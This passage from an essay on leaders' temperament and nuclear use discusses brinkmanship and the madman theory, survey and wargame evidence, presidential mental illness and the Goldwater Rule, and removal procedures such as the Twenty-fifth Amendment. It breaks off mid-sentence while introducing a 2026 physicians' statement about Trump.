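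In the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, Post, Slovic and McDermott argue that these results apply to leaders because presidents and advisers have the same kind of brain as everyone else, and expertise does not protect them from psychic numbing or misleading comparisons. They are probably right about numbing, since nobody has practice imagining 2 million deaths. But leaders also know more than survey respondents, are accountable for the result and can ask for options they were not offered.

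Presidents have been much more restrained in real wars than the surveys would suggest. More than 36,000 Americans died in Korea and more than 58,000 in Vietnam, both within or above the range in Slovic's scenarios, and no president used a nuclear weapon in either war. Those presidents had to worry about the Soviet Union and China, whereas the survey's Iran has no powerful ally, so the contrast is not a fair test of whether presidents think differently from the public. It is still a good reason not to read a survey result of 50 per cent as the chance that a president would strike.

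Wargames put officials and officers in more realistic positions. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), Reid Pauly studied declassified records of American political-military games and found that the players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against opponents who had none. A 1983 game called Proud Prophet ended differently. It used real war plans, and the defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs secretly took part. According to the strategist Paul Bracken, American attempts at limited nuclear strikes led to an all-out exchange that killed about half a billion people. The players were following existing strategy, so the outcome is better evidence about the strategy than about anyone's temperament.

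Fred Kaplan's *The Bomb* (2020) describes another pair of games that comes close to an ideal experiment, because two groups faced the same crisis. During Barack Obama's second term, officials played out a scenario in which Russia had invaded a Baltic state and fired a small nuclear weapon at NATO troops. A group of deputies decided to respond with conventional forces alone. Their bosses played the same scenario and chose a nuclear strike on Belarus, which had taken no part in the attack. Experienced officials can evidently disagree about nuclear use as sharply as the public does. But each group played only once, so a single persuasive speaker could have caused the difference.

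Larger samples of officials are rare. In late 2024 and early 2025, researchers asked 103 members of the British Parliament and 826 American and British government employees to imagine advising their leader after an Iranian chemical attack had killed 4,700 of their country's troops. Among those who read that 81 per cent of the public opposed a nuclear response, 34 per cent of the American employees, 26 per cent of the British employees and 19 per cent of the members of Parliament said they would be likely to advise one. Among those who read that 81 per cent of the public supported it, the figures were 57, 42 and 35 per cent. The difference among members of Parliament was just short of statistical significance. The employees came from the same online platform as Slovic's respondents, so few of them are likely to have advised a head of government. Respondents were also imagining advising a nuclear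 response, which is easier than ordering one.

The poll had less effect in a second scenario, in which North Korea had already used nuclear weapons. But in the first scenario, where the choice was whether to use them first, officials paid attention to what the public wanted. So a survey showing that half of Americans would accept a strike could slightly raise the chance of one, even if the president reasoned differently from the respondents.

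## Whether a calm and rational leader is what deterrence needs

It is alarming that surveys find many people willing to accept a nuclear strike, but deterrence works only if opponents believe that somebody might order one. The fourth premise of the argument from temperament is that we know which dispositions a leader should have, and most people would name calmness and rationality. But the economist Thomas Schelling, a leading theorist of deterrence, wrote that it does not always help to be "fully rational, cool-headed, and in control of oneself".

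### Threats that nobody would carry out

When two states can each destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, neither gains anything by starting a nuclear war. If one state's leader threatens war over a disputed city, an opponent who thinks that leader is rational should expect a bluff, because losing the city is far better than losing the country. A threat to retaliate can also look like a bluff, because firing back may not save anyone once an enemy's missiles have landed.

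Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a leader who cannot believably threaten to start a war can still threaten to raise the risk of one. He imagined two climbers chained together at the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to push the other off, since both would die, but either can move closer to the edge or dance about on loose gravel, where a slip might kill them both. The climber who cares less about the quarrel should give in first. Schelling called creating such a shared risk a "threat that leaves something to chance". Using it to press an opponent is brinkmanship.

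Suppose, in an invented example, that an opponent values what is in dispute at 2 and would lose 100 in a nuclear war. It loses 2 if it yields, while its expected loss from standing firm is 100 multiplied by the risk of war, so it should yield once that risk exceeds 2 per cent. If it puts the risk at 1 per cent against a steady leader and 3 per cent against a volatile one, only the volatile leader will win the dispute.

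If the opponent's estimates are right, though, volatility also raises the risk of war when an opponent stands firm. Some opponents will value the dispute at 5 rather than 2, and will stand firm at a risk of 3 per cent. If half of all opponents do so, the volatile leader wins half of his disputes without a fight and runs a 3 per cent risk in the rest, an average of 1.5 per cent. The steady leader wins none without a fight but runs a risk of only 1 per cent. On these figures, volatility makes war less likely only if more than two-thirds of opponents yield.

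A calm leader can engage in brinkmanship too, deliberately taking risks as large as any that an angry leader would take. Pauly and McDermott quote instructions that Kennedy sent to NATO's commander, Lauris Norstad, during the Berlin crisis in October 1961. The possible steps included "selective nuclear attacks" to show that the West was willing to use nuclear weapons, and Kennedy acknowledged that the Soviet Union might respond with an unrestrained attack. He weighed these risks in a letter, with time to think.

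### Where the chance comes from

In 1985 the political scientist Robert Powell pointed out a gap in Schelling's theory. After an accident someone still has to decide to launch, and a rational leader would not. Powell concluded that if such an irrational launch is implausible, "there is nothing to be left to chance". Pauly and McDermott illustrate the problem with Schelling's climbers, saying that a climber who slips will probably land on a ledge and then have to choose whether to jump.

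Pauly and McDermott argue that leaders keep control of the nuclear decision but do not always make it rationally. A leader may be furious, humiliated or mistaken, and the opponent knows this, so human emotion creates the element of chance. Pauly and McDermott describe three mechanisms: accidents, self-control and control of others.

Accidents matter because leaders have to respond to them under strain. During the Cuban missile crisis, an American U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace, and the American fighters that took off in response carried nuclear air-to-air missiles, as standard alert procedures required. Leaders can also deliberately make accidents more likely, for instance by having pilots fly dangerously close to enemy aircraft.

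Leaders can lose self-control through panic or a desire for revenge, and even those who keep it may act on a false alarm. Governments sometimes draw attention to the risk that their leaders will lose self-control. When Kissinger told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, in October 1973 that Washington would not accept Soviet troops in the Middle East, Dobrynin replied that in Moscow "they have become so angry, they want troops".

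Leaders may also be unable to control other people. A commander may fire without permission, and in a limited war the enemy decides whether to escalate further. In 1757 the French general Louis-Joseph de Montcalm warned the British garrison of Fort William Henry that once his cannon opened fire, he might be unable to restrain his Indigenous allies. The British held out for another week, then surrendered when he promised them safe passage. His allies had come for plunder and felt that the terms cheated them of it. They attacked the retreating column, and Montcalm could not keep his promise because, as he had warned, he could not restrain them.

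Pauly and McDermott have a good reply to Powell, since any leader who might act irrationally poses some risk. But they support it mainly with historical examples, which cannot show how large the risk is. Experiments on how anger and fear alter choices have also had mixed results. In Hymans and colleagues' discussion of the article, Joshua Rovner raised the possibility that such threats neither win concessions nor cause escalation.

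Their reply also gives no reason to want an unusually emotional leader. If ordinary human emotion makes retaliation possible, a patient and reasonable president has enough of it, because nobody can be sure what such a person would do after an American city was destroyed. Deterrence does not require retaliation to be certain. If an enemy would gain 10 from an attack and lose 100 if the victim retaliated, a chance of retaliation above about 10 per cent should be enough to deter the attack. A reputation for volatility would matter more in disputes over small stakes, where a nuclear threat is hardest to believe.

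### Becoming someone who would retaliate

Philosophers have asked whether it could be right to become a person who would carry out such a threat. *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (Kavka, 1978) imagines a state that can probably prevent an unjust nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate against millions of innocent people. The intention would very likely work. But if the attack came anyway, Kavka supposes that retaliating would do vastly more harm than good and might even destroy the human race, so it would be wrong. He draws three conclusions, each contradicting a common moral belief.

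1. It can be right to intend to do something that it would be wrong to do.
2. A fully rational and good person could not form this intention, even though forming it would be right. Such a person would know that retaliation was wrong and would expect not to go through with it.
3. It could therefore be right for good people to try to make themselves worse, so that they become able to form the intention.

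Many people reject the first conclusion. McMahan writes in *Deterrence and Deontology* that the most familiar moral objection to nuclear deterrence is that it involves a wrongful intention. He does not accept this objection, though he opposes nuclear deterrence on other grounds.

Kavka illustrated the second conclusion with his 1983 "toxin puzzle." In it, a billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that would make you ill for a day. You would have the money before it was time to drink, so you would then have no reason to drink the toxin. Since you know this now, it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to.

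David Gauthier argued in 1984 that a rational person could form the intention to retaliate and could also act on it. MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, sets out the core of his argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. It is rational to form an intention if forming it gives the best expected result.
2. In some cases, intending to retaliate gives the best expected result, even allowing for the chance that deterrence fails.
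3. If it was rational to form an intention, it is rational to act on it in the circumstances that it was meant for.
4. Retaliation is therefore rational in these cases if deterrence fails, even though it makes things worse.

The second premise is easy to satisfy. Suppose an attack would do a country 80 units of harm, and retaliating would bring the total to 100. If the chance of an attack is 10 per cent without the intention to retaliate and 1 per cent with it, forming the intention reduces the expected harm from 8 units to 1.

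The third premise is much more doubtful. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, agreed that it could be in our interests to be disposed to carry out our threats, but denied that this would make it rational to carry them out. In the example above, retaliating after an attack adds 20 to the cost and brings no benefit. The philosopher David Lewis, in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (1984), similarly held that it can be rational to commit oneself to behaving irrationally, and good to commit oneself to doing evil, though the behavior would still be irrational and evil.

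Gauthier later gave up his defense of carrying out failed threats. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he proposed that people should carry out a plan only if they can expect to end up better off than if they had never adopted it. Keeping a promise can pass this test because the promise may have brought help in return, but carrying out a failed threat cannot, because the person would have been better off never making it.

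Voters can avoid the difficulty in Kavka's second conclusion. Someone who thinks retaliation would be wrong, and could never intend it, can still vote for a candidate who would order it and hope the occasion never comes. In *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, Kroon discusses the criticism that the people who carry out a policy of deterrence must be immoral, irrational or both, which makes such a vote look disturbing.

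But deterrence may not need anyone to have this intention. Lewis thought that in the real world the weapons themselves deter, since no enemy could safely count on restraint. For example, outsiders do not know whether a prime minister's sealed letters aboard British submarines order retaliation, and by convention the letters are destroyed unread when the prime minister leaves office. A letter that forbade retaliation would deter an enemy as well as one that ordered it, provided that the prime minister's character or conduct did not reveal the choice.

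### Nixon's alert of October 1969

Daniel Ellsberg, then a strategist at the RAND Corporation, explained in a 1959 lecture how seeming mad could help a blackmailer. The victim might believe a ruinous threat if the blackmailer seemed "at least 1% likely to do anything", or seemed to care so much about winning that he would accept any loss. *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (McManus, 2019) reports that Ellsberg said he had meant this as a warning about how America's enemies might behave, not as advice.

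Nixon adopted a similar idea, although Ellsberg doubted that Nixon got it from him. H. R. Haldeman, Nixon's chief of staff, wrote in his memoirs that Nixon called it "the Madman Theory" and wanted North Vietnam to believe he might do anything to end the war. *The Limits of the Madman Theory* (McManus, 2025) describes how Leonard Garment, a White House adviser, told Soviet officials on Kissinger's instructions that Nixon was "more than a little paranoid" and capable of "barbaric cruelty".

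In October 1969 Nixon secretly raised the alert level of some American nuclear forces. He hoped Soviet leaders would notice, become frightened and press North Vietnam to negotiate. Eighteen B-52 bombers carrying thermonuclear weapons flew toward Soviet airspace, turned away and circled nearby. Nixon also told Kissinger to shake his head at the Soviet ambassador and say that the president was "out of control".

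Nixon's alert did not bring a settlement. According to *Why Trump's Madman Act Doesn't Work* (Seitz and Talmadge, 2025), Moscow eventually detected it but could not tell what it meant. Some evidence suggests that Soviet officials connected it with their border conflict with China. The North Vietnamese recognized that Nixon was putting on an act. Nguyen Co Thach, a senior diplomat, later said that Nixon wanted to seem unpredictable, but that his "stick" was getting smaller as American troops went home.

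The bluff was also dangerous. One base used untrained crews to load the bombers, and two B-52s flew so close together that the Air Force called the operation unsafe in a classified report. Still, one failure is weak evidence against the madman theory, especially since Nixon's signal was obscure and the troop withdrawals would have weakened any threat he made.

### Reputations for madness

A threat works only if the opponent also believes the implied promise not to attack if it yields. Someone who hears "stop or I'll shoot" has a reason to stop only if stopping is likely to prevent the shot. In the earlier example, let r be the risk of war if the opponent stands firm and s the risk if it yields. The opponent's expected loss is now 2 + 100s if it yields and 100r if it stands firm, so it should yield only if r exceeds s by more than 2 percentage points. A leader who might attack whatever the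 opponent does raises both risks. If r is 3 per cent and s is 1.5 per cent, the gap is only 1.5 points, so the opponent should stand firm.

McManus (2019) uses similar reasoning to explain why some reputations for madness might help a leader and others might do harm. She distinguishes leaders who seem to pursue extreme goals rationally from those who seem to act without weighing the consequences. She also considers whether opponents expect either kind of madness only in certain situations or all the time. The table gives her predictions and the case she chose for each.

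| How the leader seems to opponents | Only on some issues or when provoked | In general |
|---|---|---|
| Rational, but with extreme goals | Helpful: Hitler over the Sudetenland in 1938 | Harmful: Saddam Hussein against George W. Bush |
| Does not weigh the consequences | Possibly helpful: Khrushchev over Berlin | Harmful: Muammar al-Qaddafi against Reagan |

British officials gave way over the Sudetenland, the German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia, partly because they hoped that Hitler was extreme only about uniting Germans. Khrushchev shouted, turned red and made nuclear threats over Berlin, but the United States stayed in the city. McManus presents the four cases as a test of whether her theory is plausible. They cannot show more than that, because the leaders also differed in their military power and their demands.

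*Crazy Like a Fox?* (McManus, 2020) measured leaders' reputations for madness by how often news reports described them as mad. McManus later corrected a coding error in the study. Reputations for madness are rare. According to Good Authority's *Perhaps Putin thinks acting crazy is a good strategy*, the press called fewer than 8 per cent of the leaders in office between 1986 and 2010 insane even once, and fewer than 2 per cent regularly.

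The study included 62,384 observations, each covering what one leader did toward another in a given year. Other countries were more likely to start military disputes with leaders who had a strong reputation for madness the year before, which is the opposite of what the madman theory predicts. This held in nearly all of McManus's alternative tests. But only about 300 of the observations involved a target with such a reputation, and Saddam Hussein appears in 12 of the 20 observations that influenced the result most. Journalists may also be more likely to call leaders mad when conflict with them is already approaching.

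McManus also examined 759 disputes that had already begun. Opponents were more likely to respond with military action when the leader who started the dispute had a strong reputation for madness. This is weaker evidence, because only about 14 of the disputes involved such a leader and the effect disappeared when she averaged reputations over five years. A slight reputation for madness made opponents less likely to respond, but only when the leader's country had less than about 40 per cent of the two countries' combined military capabilities. Such a reputation might therefore help North Korea against the United States, but not the reverse.

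These results apply only indirectly to nuclear crises, since many of the leaders best known for madness, such as Saddam, Slobodan Milošević and Robert Mugabe, had no nuclear weapons. Recent cases involving nuclear states are more relevant but harder to interpret. After Putin invaded Ukraine in 2022, Boris Johnson, then the British prime minister, suggested that Putin might be "an irrational actor". Putin's nuclear threats probably delayed some Western weapons, but Ukraine's allies later sent tanks, fighter jets and long-range missiles. The Biden administration warned that it would answer a small nuclear strike with a severe conventional attack. Janice Gross Stein, who also took part in the discussion by Hymans and colleagues, considers this an example of managing escalation carefully without making nuclear threats in return. Putin did not use a nuclear weapon, but nobody outside his government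 knows whether he would have done so without the warning.

Kim Jong Un and Donald Trump threatened each other in 2017 and met in 2018. Trump credits his aggressive approach with getting Kim to negotiate, while McManus thinks Kim's unpredictability helped him get a meeting that raised his prestige. Both could be right, but North Korea kept its nuclear weapons.

*Madmen and Nuclear Weapons* (Wittner, 2026) recounts that Trump warned Iran in April 2026 that "a whole civilization will die tonight", and that in September he spoke at the United Nations of annihilating the country. Iran had not given in by the time of the September speech, which suggests that the threats were not a quick way to win. But Iran also had reasons to resist that were unrelated to whether its leaders thought Trump was volatile.

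### Seeming volatile and being volatile

Opponents respond to how a leader seems, while the danger of an irrational order depends on what the leader is really like. A steady leader who seems volatile might gain a bargaining advantage at little extra risk, apart from accidents and the chance that a frightened opponent strikes first. A volatile leader who seems steady adds to the danger without gaining that advantage. Shortly before Trump first took office, LSE's *Trump's foreign policy is unlikely to benefit from a "Madman" advantage* similarly argued that seeming mad might have benefits but that real madness would probably lead to strategic errors. It left open whether Trump's volatility was genuine.

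Outsiders struggle to tell a leader who is feigning volatility from one who is volatile, because a good actor does what a volatile person would do. If both are equally likely to shout at an ambassador, the shouting doesn't help distinguish them. Retreats are more informative, since someone who doesn't care about consequences should not back down when they get worse. Seitz and Talmadge point out that Trump dropped his most extreme tariffs after markets fell in April 2025, which suggests that he is reckless but still sensitive to consequences. He might not respond to the consequences of a war in the same way.

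The same conduct can also have several explanations. Putin's invasion of Ukraine could have come from irrationality, bad information about Ukrainian resistance, or a rational pursuit of goals that few Western leaders share. After Trump's speech at the United Nations, the nuclear policy analyst Joe Cirincione argued that Trump had become more willing to use nuclear weapons as his stalemate with Iran continued. Hilden's *State Department insider reveals Trump's plan for 'nuclear genocide'* reported this argument, but its headline presented it as a plan. The speech is evidence of what Trump was willing to say, but a president trying to make Iran think him capable of anything might have said the same.

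Meeting a leader does not always help in judging him. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, called Hitler "half mad" on 3 September 1938, then met him later that month and told his cabinet that he had seen "no signs of insanity". Chamberlain may have been right that Hitler could calculate, but a leader's calmness and rationality do not protect others if his goals are monstrous.

McManus cites research by Seanon Wong on the Berlin crisis suggesting that anger can influence bargaining when it comes from a normally stoic leader. An opponent who has seen that leader stay calm through earlier disputes has more reason to take the anger seriously and to expect it to end with the dispute. Together with McManus's results, this makes steadiness the better choice for a powerful nuclear state, even for making threats believable.

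The people closest to a leader can often tell an act from a real loss of control, but they have reasons to mislead everyone else. In 1969 Nixon wanted Soviet officials to believe he was unstable, so his aides told them he was. In 1973 Kissinger put off the British prime minister's call because he believed Nixon was drunk and wanted to hide it. Even Nixon may not have known how much of his volatility was an act. Pauly and McDermott suggest that his drinking probably left him with less control over himself than he believed.

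## Mental illness, incapacity and unfitness: three different judgements

When Kissinger put off the British prime minister's call in October 1973, he had decided that Nixon could not do his job that evening. He did not need to believe that Nixon was mentally ill or too dangerous to be president even when sober. Critics have made all three claims about Nixon, often as if they were the same, but each needs different evidence.

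A person has a mental illness if their symptoms meet the medical criteria for a recognized disorder. Incapacity means being unable to do the job, whatever the cause, while unfitness means being able to do it but too likely to do it dangerously or badly. The argument from temperament is about unfitness, but people often make it in medical terms, perhaps because a diagnosis sounds more objective than a complaint about someone's character.

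### How each can occur alone

Lincoln probably had a mental illness, and he governed well. His son Willie died in February 1862. After the Union army lost the Second Battle of Bull Run that summer, Lincoln told his cabinet that he felt almost ready to hang himself, according to the BBC's *The mental rigours of being US president*. A president who said this today would probably face demands to give up the nuclear briefcase. Within a month of the remark, Lincoln had announced the Emancipation Proclamation, and by November he had dismissed George McClellan, the general who kept failing to attack.

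A sedated president is unable to do the job but need not have any disorder. George W. Bush in 2002 and 2007, and Joe Biden in 2021, formally handed their powers to their vice presidents for an hour or two while they had colonoscopies. Reagan did not do this in March 1981, when surgeons operated on him after an assassination attempt. Aides had the papers ready but nobody signed them, so Reagan kept sole authority over nuclear weapons while he was unconscious for part of that afternoon.

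Andrew Jackson was arguably reckless without being ill or incapable. In 1806 he killed a man in a duel. In 1818, as a general, he seized Spanish forts in Florida and executed two British subjects, which could have started a war with Spain or Britain. Psychiatrists who later studied his life found no disorder, according to The New York Sun's *Presidential Psychiatry*. A voter in 1828 could reasonably have thought Jackson too dangerous to be president, but would have had to base that judgement on his actions.

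Illness and incapacity can also occur together. A stroke in October 1919 left Woodrow Wilson partly paralyzed, and he was depressed and paranoid for the rest of his presidency. His wife, Edith, controlled much of what reached him. *Mental incapacity in high office* (Smith, Bhugra and colleagues, 2025) describes how, as Christian VII of Denmark became more disturbed in the eighteenth century, his doctor, Johann Friedrich Struensee, became the country's real ruler. When leaders cannot govern, other people usually make the decisions for them, and the public may not know who those people are.

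### Illness in past presidents

In 2006 Jonathan Davidson, Kathryn Connor and Marvin Swartz, psychiatrists at Duke University, published a study of mental illness in 37 presidents, ending with Nixon, based on biographies and other secondary sources. The Duke Chronicle's *Study posits presidents had mental illness* (2006) explains that they compared each man's symptoms with the criteria in the DSM-IV, the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnosis. They also considered whether the symptoms had lasted and caused him real difficulty, and rated how confident they were that he had been ill.

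Eighteen of the presidents, or 49 per cent, met the criteria for a disorder at some point in their lives. Depression was the most common, at 24 per cent, followed by anxiety, bipolar disorder and alcohol problems at 8 per cent each. The Tufts Daily's *When heads of state don't have their heads on straight* (2006) lists ten presidents who showed signs of a disorder while in office. The psychiatrists found evidence that the disorder had interfered with the performance of all of them except Theodore Roosevelt.

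Lincoln, one of the nine, may have governed less well than he would have in good health, but still better than most healthy presidents. So evidence that an illness impairs a leader doesn't by itself establish that the leader can't do the job, or that a healthy rival would do it better.

The psychiatrists found no evidence that a president's mental illness had caused a national catastrophe. Franklin Pierce's case comes closest. Shortly before his inauguration in 1853, his eleven-year-old son died in a train accident that Pierce survived. Davidson told the BBC that Pierce's depression led him to give up any real executive role while the country drifted toward civil war. But the country kept drifting toward war under his successor, James Buchanan, in whom the psychiatrists found no disorder. Historians usually rank both men among the worst presidents.

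Only five of the presidents in the study commanded nuclear weapons, and three of them, Eisenhower, Johnson and Nixon, received a diagnosis. Truman, the only leader under whom a country has used nuclear weapons in war, did not. Five presidents are far too few to show whether mental illness affects nuclear risk, but their record doesn't support the idea that a diagnosis identifies dangerous leaders.

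The figure of 49 per cent is also less precise than it looks. Swartz thought his team had missed some cases by relying on biographers, but hindsight about failed presidencies could have led them to count too many. The category is broad and includes William Howard Taft's sleep apnea and Coolidge's social phobia, which few people have in mind when they worry about a mentally ill president. The psychiatrists noted that the rate was similar to that in the general population, but with only 37 men, an underlying rate anywhere from about a third to two-thirds could have produced this result.

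During Trump's first term, journalists began to cite the study as a precedent for judging his mental health from outside. Swartz objected, saying in Duke Today's *An Old Paper on Presidential Mental Health Gets New Attention* (2018) that the history of the presidency does not connect mental illness with unfitness for duty. He had also asked an ethicist at the American Psychiatric Association whether the study broke the association's rules. The ethicist replied that the study should not have made diagnoses, but had qualified its conclusions well enough to be acceptable.

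### The Goldwater Rule

The rule that worried Swartz dates from the 1964 election. After the Republicans nominated Goldwater, the magazine *Fact* sent 12,356 psychiatrists a one-question survey asking whether he was psychologically fit to be president. Of the 2,417 who replied, 1,189 said he was unfit, 657 said he was fit and 571 said they did not know enough about him.

In 1964, the cover of Fact magazine announced that 1,189 psychiatrists considered Barry Goldwater psychologically unfit to be president. They were about half of those who replied but fewer than one in ten of those who received the survey, and psychiatrists who feared Goldwater had more reason to reply. The question was about fitness, but many respondents gave diagnoses. Some called him "paranoid" or "grossly psychotic", and a few compared him to Hitler or Stalin.

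Goldwater lost the election and then sued the magazine and its editor, Ralph Ginzburg, for libel. A jury awarded him $1 in compensation and $75,000 in punitive damages, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in 1969. As a public figure, Goldwater had to prove that the defendants had published falsehoods knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth. The verdict was about the defendants' conduct and did not settle whether a psychiatrist can judge someone from a distance.

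The American Psychiatric Association adopted what is now called the Goldwater Rule in 1973. Its members may discuss psychiatric issues in general, but may not offer a professional opinion about a public figure without examining that person and getting permission to speak. In 2017 the association's ethics committee clarified that the rule covers all professional opinions, including that someone is healthy. On this reading, the rule applies equally to Davidson's comment to the BBC that Trump was not mentally ill and to the comment by another psychiatrist, Nassir Ghaemi, in the same article that Trump had "classic manic symptoms". The two men knew of much the same public behavior but reached opposite conclusions.

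The American Psychiatric Association's *APA Remains Committed to Supporting Goldwater Rule* (2017) gives three reasons for the rule: the public figure has not consented to a psychiatric evaluation, a psychiatrist who skips the examination and medical history departs from the profession's established methods, and psychiatrists' comments on public figures can add to the stigma of mental illness. Allen Frances, who led the group that wrote the DSM-IV and is a fierce critic of Trump, also objects on grounds of stigma. He told Duke Today that people with real mental disorders are almost always well behaved, so it insults them to attribute a politician's bad behavior to illness.

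Defenders of the Goldwater Rule also fear political misuse of diagnosis. *Politicization of psychiatry and the improvement of ethical standards in the 1970s* describes how Soviet psychiatrists diagnosed dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia" and confined them in institutions. But these psychiatrists usually did examine the people they diagnosed, so requiring an examination would not have prevented the abuse. They needed independence from the state, which the rule does not provide.

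### What an interview adds

Lilienfeld, Miller and Lynam (2017) accepted in *The Goldwater Rule* that the rule may once have been defensible, but argued that it now depends on doubtful science. Lilienfeld summarized the evidence in *The role of psychiatrists in the age of Trump*. An interview depends largely on what people say about themselves, which is often less accurate than what those who know them say. Interviewers usually cannot tell when someone is trying to make a good impression. When there is already plenty of evidence about a person's behavior, adding an interview sometimes makes the diagnosis less accurate.

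Psychiatrists already judge people they have not met when they review records for insurance companies or testify about the mental state of people who have killed themselves. Politicians leave far more evidence of their behavior than most patients do, including decades of speeches, interviews and social media posts.

This is a good case against a complete ban, but it is weaker for presidents than for most people. Friends and relatives who describe an ordinary person to a researcher have little reason to lie, but the people who know a president well include aides who depend on him, former aides he has dismissed and authors with books to sell. Much of a politician's public behavior is also a performance, such as Nixon's deliberate show of madness.

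The value of an examination also depends on the condition. A personality disorder is a pattern of behavior over many years, so a long public record might be better evidence of it than an hour in a doctor's office. Diagnosing dementia, a brain tumor or the side effects of a medicine may require memory tests, scans or blood tests, which more video cannot replace.

Even a correct diagnosis might not help much. Frances thinks critics should concentrate on a politician's behavior. Lilienfeld replied that a diagnosis can support predictions that the behavior alone does not. People with narcissistic personality disorder, for instance, tend to make good first impressions that fade within months, and they rarely change their self-serving behavior. This helps predict what it would be like to work for such a leader, but nobody has comparable evidence about how people with the disorder respond to a missile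 warning.

Lilienfeld, Miller and Lynam argued that suitably qualified psychologists may sometimes have a "duty to inform" the public. But Lilienfeld thought that even if the rule were abolished, mental health professionals should usually stay silent about public figures. When they did speak, he thought they should stay close to observable behavior. He had just read a book of essays on Trump by psychiatrists and other experts, and thought many of the essays speculated too much about Trump's childhood and unconscious conflicts.

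The journal that published Lilienfeld, Miller and Lynam's article also published replies to it. In *Diagnosing at a distance*, McNally (2018) asked whether the rule is still relevant. In *Questioning the Goldwater Rule*, Davis (2018) accepted much of the scientific case, and added that James Parkinson's original cases of the disease named after him included a man he had seen only from across a street. But Davis thought the rule should stay because leaders, like everyone else, are entitled to medical privacy. He thought a psychologist with well-founded worries should make them known, though not on prime-time television. He argued that fitness to serve is a legal question, and that experts should give their opinions in a legal process where lawyers from both sides can challenge them.

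Such a process would be much better than a magazine survey, but it may not exist. Smith and colleagues report that in many democracies the law on a leader's mental incapacity is poorly defined, untested or missing. They expect autocracies to be worse, since an autocrat's government can conceal an illness and ignore any rules. The United States has a procedure, but it does not require anyone to hear medical evidence.

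### Missile crews and presidents

Under the Personnel Reliability Program, which began in the early 1960s, American military commanders must certify everyone who guards, maintains or controls nuclear weapons. Officials check each person's security and medical records, and the certifying officer interviews them. After that, supervisors and colleagues have to report any sign of trouble, such as heavy drinking, a family crisis or careless work. A commander can suspend someone from nuclear duties the same day.

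The program covers illness, incapacity and unfitness without having to separate them. A sailor who takes a strong painkiller after dental work may lose access to the weapons for a few days, while a sailor with a record of poor judgment may lose it permanently. A reasonable doubt about someone's reliability is enough, without proof that they would do anything dangerous. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, roughly 5,000 people a year lost their certification, out of a little over 100,000 in the program.

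In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to serve on a missile crew, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force, which held that he did not need to know, removed him from the training and later discharged him.

The reliability program in its present form could not cover a president, because it depends on a superior who can suspend the person, and the president has no superior. The White House physician is often a military officer and so serves under the president. The Constitution also sets qualifications of age, citizenship and residence for the presidency, and Congress probably cannot add a psychiatric one by ordinary law.

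Mistakes also have different consequences. If a commander wrongly suspends a missile officer, another officer takes the shift, but wrongly removing a president overturns an election. If presidents lost their authority at the rate typical of the program around 1980, 5 per cent a year, nearly one in five would lose it within a four-year term (1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.19). This might be worthwhile if the program were good at identifying dangerous people, but it is hard to know how often it is wrong, because an officer who loses certification never gets the chance to show that the doubts were mistaken.

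The standard for presidents comes from the Twenty-fifth Amendment, which the states ratified in 1967. Section 3 lets presidents hand over power voluntarily, as Bush and Biden did. Under Section 4, the vice president and a majority of the cabinet can declare that the president is "unable to discharge the powers and duties of ...". The vice president takes over immediately. If the president disputes the declaration, the vice president and cabinet have four days to repeat it. If they do, the president returns to power unless two-thirds of both houses of Congress agree within about three weeks that he or she is unable to serve.

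No vice president has ever used Section 4. Congress may create another body to take the cabinet's place but has not done so. *Open Letter to Congress on Trump and the 25th Amendment* (2026) called on Congress to create one by law, arguing that Trump's vice president and cabinet could not judge him fairly.

The test in Section 4 is inability, which the amendment does not define. A president in a coma clearly meets it, but one who is alert, understands the briefing and is eager to order a strike probably does not, however dangerous that eagerness might be. The amendment's drafters did not intend it as a way to remove presidents for bad or unpopular decisions. Impeachment is available for serious misconduct, but a volatile temper is not in itself an offense. The reliability program would suspend a missile officer over doubts that are left to the voters when they concern a president.

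### Biden's capacity in 2024

Doubts about Biden mainly concerned incapacity. In February 2024 Robert Hur, a special counsel who had investigated Biden's handling of classified documents, wrote that a jury would probably see Biden as an elderly man with a poor memory. The Republican congressman Jim Jordan said Biden "isn't fit for office". Two years later Raskin (2026), a Democratic congressman, cited Jordan's words in a letter questioning Trump's capacity. Also in February 2024, Biden's doctor declared him fit for duty, and the White House said the doctor had seen no need for a cognitive test.

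Biden and his aides rejected the doubts until a debate with Trump on 27 June, in which he repeatedly lost his train of thought. He withdrew from the election on 21 July. Some Republicans then argued that if he was not fit to run he was not fit to stay in office. This does not follow, because a second term would have lasted until he was 86, and a person could reasonably think that Biden was able to do the job that summer but would not be four years later.

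His critics also said he was already unable to do it. In October 2025 Republicans on the House Oversight Committee published a report alleging that aides had hidden his decline and used an autopen, a machine that copies a signature, on documents he might not have approved. Biden said he had made the decisions himself, and Democrats on the committee rejected the report's conclusions. An autopen signature cannot settle the matter, since it shows only that a machine signed the document.

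The debate and Hur's interview are good evidence that Biden's memory and fluency had declined, but weaker evidence about whether he could still weigh options and decide. After the debate, some aides told the news site Axios that he was dependably engaged between about 10 a.m. and 4 p.m. This may be the most relevant evidence for a nuclear crisis, because a missile warning could come at any hour. But tiredness late in the day falls well short of inability, and Biden's doctors published no test that could show how serious the tiredness was.

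### The physicians' statement on Trump in 2026

The complaints about Trump in 2026 combined all three judgements. After he threatened Iran's civilization on 7 April, some Democrats called for his removal. Rep. John Larson's office announced in *Trump's rhetoric on Iran war sparks wave of calls for his removal* (2026) that he had filed articles of impeachment. Others wanted the cabinet to use the Twenty-fifth Amendment.

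On 30 April, 36 physicians and other mental health experts declared Trump "mentally unfit" and called for his removal by lawful means. IPPNW's *Medical Experts Declare President Trump Too Unstable to Remain in Office* (2026) reproduces their statement. IPPNW is International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, and one of its founders signed. The signatories said that they had not examined Trump and were not offering a formal diagnosis. They based their opinion on his public words and conduct, including:

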